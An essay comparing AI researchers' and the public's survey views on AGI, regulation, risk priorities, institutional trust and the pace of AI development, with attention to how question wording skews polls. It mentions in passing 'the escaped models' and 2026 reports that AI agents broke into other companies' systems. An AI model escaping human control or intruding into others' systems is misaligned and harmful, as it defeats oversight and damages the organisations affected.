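In UCL's much larger survey, 51% of respondents in 2024 agreed that AGI is inevitable (about 2,200 people), 24% disagreed (about 1,000) and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that they were also more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

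Yet the believers in AGI also worried more about catastrophe. About 5% of them gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of disbelievers, who were more concerned about hype (10% against 2%). Believing in AGI apparently makes people see it as more important, but not necessarily as good news. Michael and colleagues found a similar link among language researchers in 2022. Of those who considered AGI an important concern, 74% thought recent research had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37% of the others.

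People who believe AGI is inevitable may want it developed quickly because they see delay as only harmful. It's also possible that people whose work aims at AGI believe it is inevitable partly because they have good reasons to hope it will succeed. Or both views could come from seeing up close how fast the models have improved. The survey statement didn't include a date, so people could agree that AGI was inevitable whether they expected it in three years or three centuries.

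A survey could test the first explanation by asking a random half of its respondents to assume that every country and company could slow down together. If believers want speed because they think nobody can stop AGI, this instruction should reduce their support for speed more than other people's. AI Impacts gave a similar instruction in 2023, but to everyone who answered the question, so its results can't show what difference the instruction made.

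## How researchers' views compare with the public's

AI researchers disagree about AI, but most of them are much more enthusiastic about it than the public. In the 2024 surveys by Pew Research Center (2025), female experts were far less optimistic than male experts, but they were still more likely than American men in general to expect AI to benefit the country. Despite the gap in optimism between experts and the public, the two groups gave nearly the same answers on regulation.

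### Three kinds of gap

The expert-public gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of experts and the public who give the same answer to a question. If 56% of experts and 17% of the public expect AI to do good, the gap is 39 points.

Researchers and the public can differ in their enthusiasm for AI, the policies they want or how they rank its risks, and they can differ on one of these while agreeing on the others. For example, a nurse might expect AI to make hospitals worse and a researcher might expect it to make them better, yet both might want a law requiring tests of diagnostic models and worry most about leaks of patients' records.

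A comparison is valid only if both groups answered the same question, with the same answer options, at about the same time. A difference in dates alone can create a gap. In 2024, 56% of Pew's experts and 58% of US adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project offered people in all 50 US states nearly the same choice, and 41% gave that answer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Comparing the 2024 experts with the 2025 public would make experts appear 15 points more likely to have this worry, although they were two points less likely to have it in the paired 2024 surveys.

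Pew Research Center has come closest to a valid comparison of researchers' views with the public's. In 2024, it asked both groups identically worded questions at nearly the same time, and all respondents lived in the United States.

### Enthusiasm and regulation in 2024

| Answer | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
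| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | +36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% | +2 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | −2 |
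| Government will go too far | 28% | 21% | +7 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% | +2 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |

The margin of error on the gap between experts and the public is about 3.5 points, so the two-point gaps on regulation and control could be due to chance. The gaps in enthusiasm are too large for that. But experts were almost as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections, and only 18% of them expected it to improve the news.

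The public and experts appear to agree closely on regulation and control partly because more of the public answered "not sure". On regulation, 21% of the public and 16% of experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% of the public and 67% of experts thought the government would do too little. On control, 26% of the public but only 4% of experts were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control. The public therefore leans further towards restriction than the overall figures suggest, though most experts lean the same way.

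The size of the gap in confidence depends on which answers are compared. At least some confidence in the government was reported by 43% of experts and 29% of the public, a gap of 14 points, but the share with little or no confidence was only nine points higher among the public. For companies, 43% of experts and 32% of the public had at least some confidence. Experts seem a little more trusting of both, but a majority of each group had little or no confidence in either.

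People can want more regulation and also doubt that the government can provide it. One university expert told Pew Research Center that regulating AI was very important but that members of Congress "don't understand it at all". Some people who answered "not far enough" may have been expressing this doubt more than a wish for strict rules.

### Which risks come first

Pew also asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible problems. The table shows the percentage of each group who were extremely or very concerned. These figures can be off by a percentage point because each is the sum of two rounded numbers.

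| Concern | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| AI impersonating people | 65% | 78% | −13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 59% | 70% | −11 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |

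Experts and the public had the same top three concerns. But the public was highly concerned about everything on the list, with only 23 percentage points between its greatest and smallest concerns, compared with 45 for experts. The two groups disagreed most about job losses. McClain and colleagues report that most of the public was highly concerned about them, compared with only a quarter of experts.

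Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years (39% compared with 64%), but many expected losses in particular occupations. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Half of experts expected fewer jobs for software engineers, about the same share as among the public. Experts may think that other jobs will replace the lost ones. They may also fear job losses less because they expect to find new work easily.

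O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) found a similar pattern in Britain, though they had expected researchers and the public to hold markedly different opinions. They took some of their 2024 questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. When asked to pick possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The next most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social interaction among researchers.

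Researchers and the public were much further apart on AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Over a third of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Researchers also cared less than the British public about whether an AI system could explain its decisions. They may have trusted accuracy tests more, or they may be less likely to face an unfavourable decision about welfare or bail.

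O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading their comparison too precisely. The public sample was surveyed about a year earlier and came only from the UK, while the researchers worked in 92 countries. But UK researchers held similar views to the rest, so nationality probably isn't the main reason for the 30-point gap on benefits. The agreement about harms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups chose from the same short list and couldn't add other worries.

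In the 2019 GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. They compared the answers with those of 2,000 US adults from 2018. Data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars were in both groups' top five.

The two groups disagreed most about the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, which the public rated 2.52 and researchers 1.77, the lowest rating they gave any issue. Where researchers had studied seems to matter, since those with a first degree from China rated it 2.26 and those with one from Europe 1.59. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers thought the danger was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. If so, part of the gap reflects doubts about institutions rather than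 a lower estimate of the risk. A rating from 2019 is a poor guide to present views, because rivalry with China is now central to the debate over the pace of development.

### Trust in the military and in international bodies

In the GovAI comparison, researchers and the public disagreed most about who should be trusted with AI. Trust scores run from 0 (no trust or confidence) to 3 (a great deal).

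| Institution | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 | −0.83 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 | −0.34 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 | −0.11 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 | +0.15 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 | +0.54 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 | +0.68 |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 | +0.77 |
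| Intergovernmental research organisation like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 | +0.78 |

The American public trusted the US military and university researchers most, giving them equal scores. Machine learning researchers in the United States trusted the military less than every American company on the list except Facebook, the US company that both they and the public trusted least. The public's scores were also closer together than the machine learning researchers', with moderate confidence in nearly everyone on the list.

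The two surveys used different questions. Researchers rated their trust in each organisation to shape AI, while the public rated its confidence in some organisations to develop AI, in others to manage it, and in a few to do both. The public survey's question about the military covered only developing AI.

The public rated some organisations on both questions, and its confidence in them was usually about 0.1 higher for developing AI than for managing it. Google scored 1.34 for developing and 1.20 for managing, Microsoft 1.40 and 1.24, and Amazon 1.33 and 1.24. A wording effect of that size could produce the small differences between researchers and the public over Google or the US government, but not the 0.83 difference over the military.

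Many researchers in the United States come from other countries and may have less reason to trust its armed forces, but this seems to explain only a little of the gap. Researchers with a first degree from the United States gave the military 0.92, which is 0.64 below the public's rating. Only 17 of them rated it, so the margin of error on that difference is about 0.4, but the difference is too large to be chance. Americans may have been expressing general respect for their armed forces, while researchers were thinking about particular uses of AI, such as weapons that choose their own targets.

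Researchers' trust in AI regulators may be closer to that of the public worldwide than to that of the American public. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Researchers surveyed in 2019, who came from many countries, ranked the three in the same order. Americans were about equally likely to trust the EU (43%) and their own government (44%).

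### The public on the pace of AI

In five national US polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
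| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | Should US AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
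| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the poll thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

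Majorities of Republicans also said AI was moving "too fast" in the Fox and Economist polls, but only 41% of Republicans told CBS News that companies should slow down or stop. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast could still oppose asking American companies to slow down, for example because of worries about China. Among all adults, 64% said AI was moving too fast in the AP-NORC poll, and 55% said companies should slow down or stop in the CBS poll, which took place about a week earlier. The difference is too big to be sampling error, though the polls differed in other ways besides the question they asked.

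It probably mattered even more that Quinnipiac asked about a halt lasting only until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, which sounds much milder than stopping for good. Thirty percent of its respondents supported that halt, but only 12% of CBS respondents wanted companies to stop. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful" systems, while CBS asked about AI research in general, which includes work that few people fear.

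The 35% of researchers who preferred slower progress in 2023 and the 64% of adults who said progress was "too fast" in 2026 differ by 29 points, but that difference means very little. Three years of rapid progress and several alarming incidents separate the two surveys. Researchers were also choosing a pace for the whole world, while adults judged the present speed in the United States without being told whether China would slow down too.

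The survey of researchers that Sandle reported in November 2026 is much closer in time. More than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, about the same as the 55% in the CBS poll. This suggests that the gap on pace may be small, like the one on regulation, but the evidence is weak because only press coverage of the researchers' survey is available. To measure the gap, a pollster would have to ask conference authors and the public AP-NORC's question in the same week.

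### Polls by groups with a stake

Campaign groups also commission polls, and theirs tend to show larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, after the escaped models and the resignations, only 12% told CBS that companies should stop. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in favour of AI during such a year, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the difference.

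The institute found that 5% of adults wanted expert-level AI as quickly as possible and 17% never wanted it. In Field's small survey of people with machine learning experience, 23% wanted AGI as quickly as possible and 7% never wanted it. This is one of the few comparisons available on a similar subject, and it suggests that researchers are keener than the public on very capable AI. But the institute's respondents could also choose to wait until scientists had shown such AI to be safe. Field did not offer that option, and many of the more cautious respondents in that survey might have chosen it.

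*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI. In the main question, people had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and 78% chose standards while 8% chose no regulation. Readers can use the report to test the poll for slant.

One way to test such a question is to check whether it treats the two options alike. The description of the standards included what they would prevent, such as AI that creates bioweapons or escapes human control, while the description of no regulation put all the responsibility on users. This made the standards sound like the solution to a frightening problem and no regulation sound like abandonment. A supporter of light regulation might have described the second option as relying on existing laws and letting small companies compete. The institute says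 that its main questions included the counterarguments, but the descriptions still favour standards.

Another test is to keep one option fixed and change the alternative, as the institute itself did with a proposal to ban a local data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. The wording of the ban was the same both times, so changing the alternative alone shifted support by 19 points. The effect was larger for a ban on systems more powerful than today's, which 63% preferred to no regulation but 21% preferred to mandatory standards. A campaigner could therefore cite the same poll to claim that most voters want a ban or that few do.

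These tests support the finding of a majority, but not its reported size. If slant had added 19 points to the 78%, the remaining 59% would still be a majority. Support for federal oversight was also lowest at 59% across the institute's eight versions of the question, and the institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the wording. Pew, which has no policy to promote, found that 58% of the public worried about too little regulation. It is fairly safe to conclude that most Americans want some binding rules for advanced AI, but not that four in five support a particular law.

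Companies can also frame survey questions in ways that favor one answer. Stanford HAI reports a survey by Ipsos and Google that asked people around the world to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. The first option got 58% and the second 41%. Mentioning medicine probably made the first option more appealing, and the question left out safety, the most common reason for regulating AI.

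### Why experts are more enthusiastic

The 39-point gap between experts and the public on AI's effect on the country is the one that most needs explaining. Differences in knowledge and personal benefit, the kind of people who become experts, and the media could all contribute.

**Knowledge.** In 2024, 98% of Pew's experts but only a third of US adults had used a chatbot. People who know a technology only by reputation might underrate what it can do. A Forecasting Research Institute panel cited in the *AI Index* supports this idea. The panel's experts expected much faster progress than the public did. In forecasts about capabilities where the two groups disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

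The US public became more concerned about AI as it heard more about it, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of its concern. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 40%, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 51%. Hearing about AI isn't the same as understanding it, but the Future of Life Institute also found that its more knowledgeable respondents saw more benefits and more dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards.

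Views on regulation also vary with education. In the 2025 survey of all 50 states, 46% of college graduates and 34% of people with no more than a high school education thought the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Almost the same share of each group thought it would go too far; the difference was that the less educated were more often unsure. This suggests that knowledge helps people form an opinion without making them trust AI.

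O'Donovan and colleagues argue that scientists and officials have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, although social research has shown that this explanation is flawed. They also cite a comparison by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits, so scientists don't seem to be more enthusiastic because they overlook the risks.

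Three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Experts' careers are in AI, which helps explain the gap. Even among people who had used chatbots, experts were more likely to have found them extremely or very helpful (61%, compared with 33% of the public). Chatbots can save hours in jobs such as programming but are of little use in others, such as driving a bus.

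Experts at universities were only slightly closer to the public than those at private companies. Of the university experts, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% at private companies, which still leaves a gap of 38 points between university experts and the public. This rules out company salaries as the main cause of the gap between experts and the public, but not self-interest in general, because university researchers also depend on AI for grants and reputation.

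**Who becomes an expert.** Pew's experts were 74% men, and half of them were Asian. In the US public, men and Asian adults are more positive about AI than other people. One can estimate how much this matters by giving the public the experts' make-up. Among US adults, 31% of Asian respondents, 19% of Hispanic ones and 15% of both White and Black ones expected AI to have a positive effect. With the experts' ethnic mix, the public's figure would be

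(50 × 31 + 5 × 19 + 32 × 15 + 2 × 15) ÷ 89 = 24%

instead of 17%. The experts' balance of men and women would raise it from 17% to about 20%. If the two effects simply add up, they account for about 10 of the 39 points. The estimate is rough, partly because the Center's figures for Asian adults represent only those who speak English. Age adds about another point. Education may matter more, since 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree, but the Center's tables don't break down the public's answers to this question by education.

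Demographics therefore leave well over 25 points unexplained. Much of the rest could come from people's choice of career, since someone who expects AI to damage society is unlikely to spend five years on a doctorate in it. The same probably applies to other fields. Earlier surveys on nanotechnology and synthetic biology, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, also found that scientists saw higher benefits and lower risks than the public did.

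Unlike researchers, who learn about AI at work, most people learn about it from the news, which may have made them more anxious. Karanam, who worked on the UCL survey, contrasts years of headlines about extinction with the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The timing fits this explanation. Concern in the United States rose in the months after ChatGPT's release, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Most Americans had still not tried a chatbot a year after that, so they can't have been reacting mainly to their own experience.

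Surveys show the public worrying about fraud, stolen data and lost jobs. If headlines about extinction had shaped these worries, extinction would probably be the main one. News coverage may have made people more anxious in general without determining what they worried about. The coverage that worried people may also have been accurate, as were the 2026 reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

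Of the four explanations, career choice and personal benefit fit the evidence best. Either would produce a wide gap in enthusiasm and a much smaller one on regulation, because someone can love their field and still think it needs rules. Experts were not far less keen on regulation than the public, which counts against the explanation that they are enthusiastic because they know AI to be safe.

### Whose views should policy follow?

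One argument for following experts is that the subject is hard. A legislator who wants to know whether removing hacking material from training data makes a model safe should ask people who have tried it. Many members of the public have no settled view on AI policy, and a third were unsure about regulation in 2025. Those who do answer can change sides when a pollster offers a different alternative. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll, which the institute calls a "clear mandate" for policymakers, had read the definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI only minutes before giving their opinions.

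The public also seems willing to give experts a large role in these decisions. In the same poll, about half of adults thought scientific organisations should determine the course of advanced AI, and AI researchers were among the sources they trusted most on safety. In 2018, Americans had as much confidence in university researchers as in the military to develop AI.

On the other hand, knowing how to build a technology doesn't give anyone the right to decide what risks other people should take. Researchers, who are mostly men with postgraduate degrees, gain more from AI than most people and are less worried about losing their jobs to it. A policy based on their priorities would put less emphasis on unemployment and loneliness, the two problems on Pew's list where the public's concern most exceeded theirs. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore want policymakers and researchers to work on the harms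 that already trouble the public, and the public to take part in decisions about AI.

Researchers, like the public, are uncertain, and their answers depend on how questions are worded. This is true of their estimates of extinction risk and of when machines will outperform people. They also disagree about the pace of development, so a government that wanted to follow expert opinion on it would have to choose which experts to follow. Policy decisions also often require knowledge outside researchers' field. Someone who designs neural networks may know little about labour markets or criminal justice.

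How much weight a government should give to experts when they disagree with the public depends largely on whether the disagreement is about facts or values. For example, experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses in truck driving. A government should give more weight to people who work on self-driving vehicles, and to economists who study transport, on factual questions such as how soon a truck can drive itself safely. But an AI researcher has no more authority than a driver on whether cheaper freight is worth the loss of those jobs, or on how much the country owes the drivers.

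Decisions about pace are harder because they depend on both expert judgment and public preferences. Experts are better placed to judge how likely a catastrophe is, though they disagree widely. The public should say how long a delay in new medicines it would accept to make a catastrophe less likely. A survey could separate these questions by giving researchers and the public the same estimate of the risk and asking how much delay they would accept to halve it. If their answers matched, any remaining gap on pace would come from different beliefs about the danger, which better evidence could narrow. Otherwise, technical evidence alone could not settle the matter, and elected politicians would have to decide.
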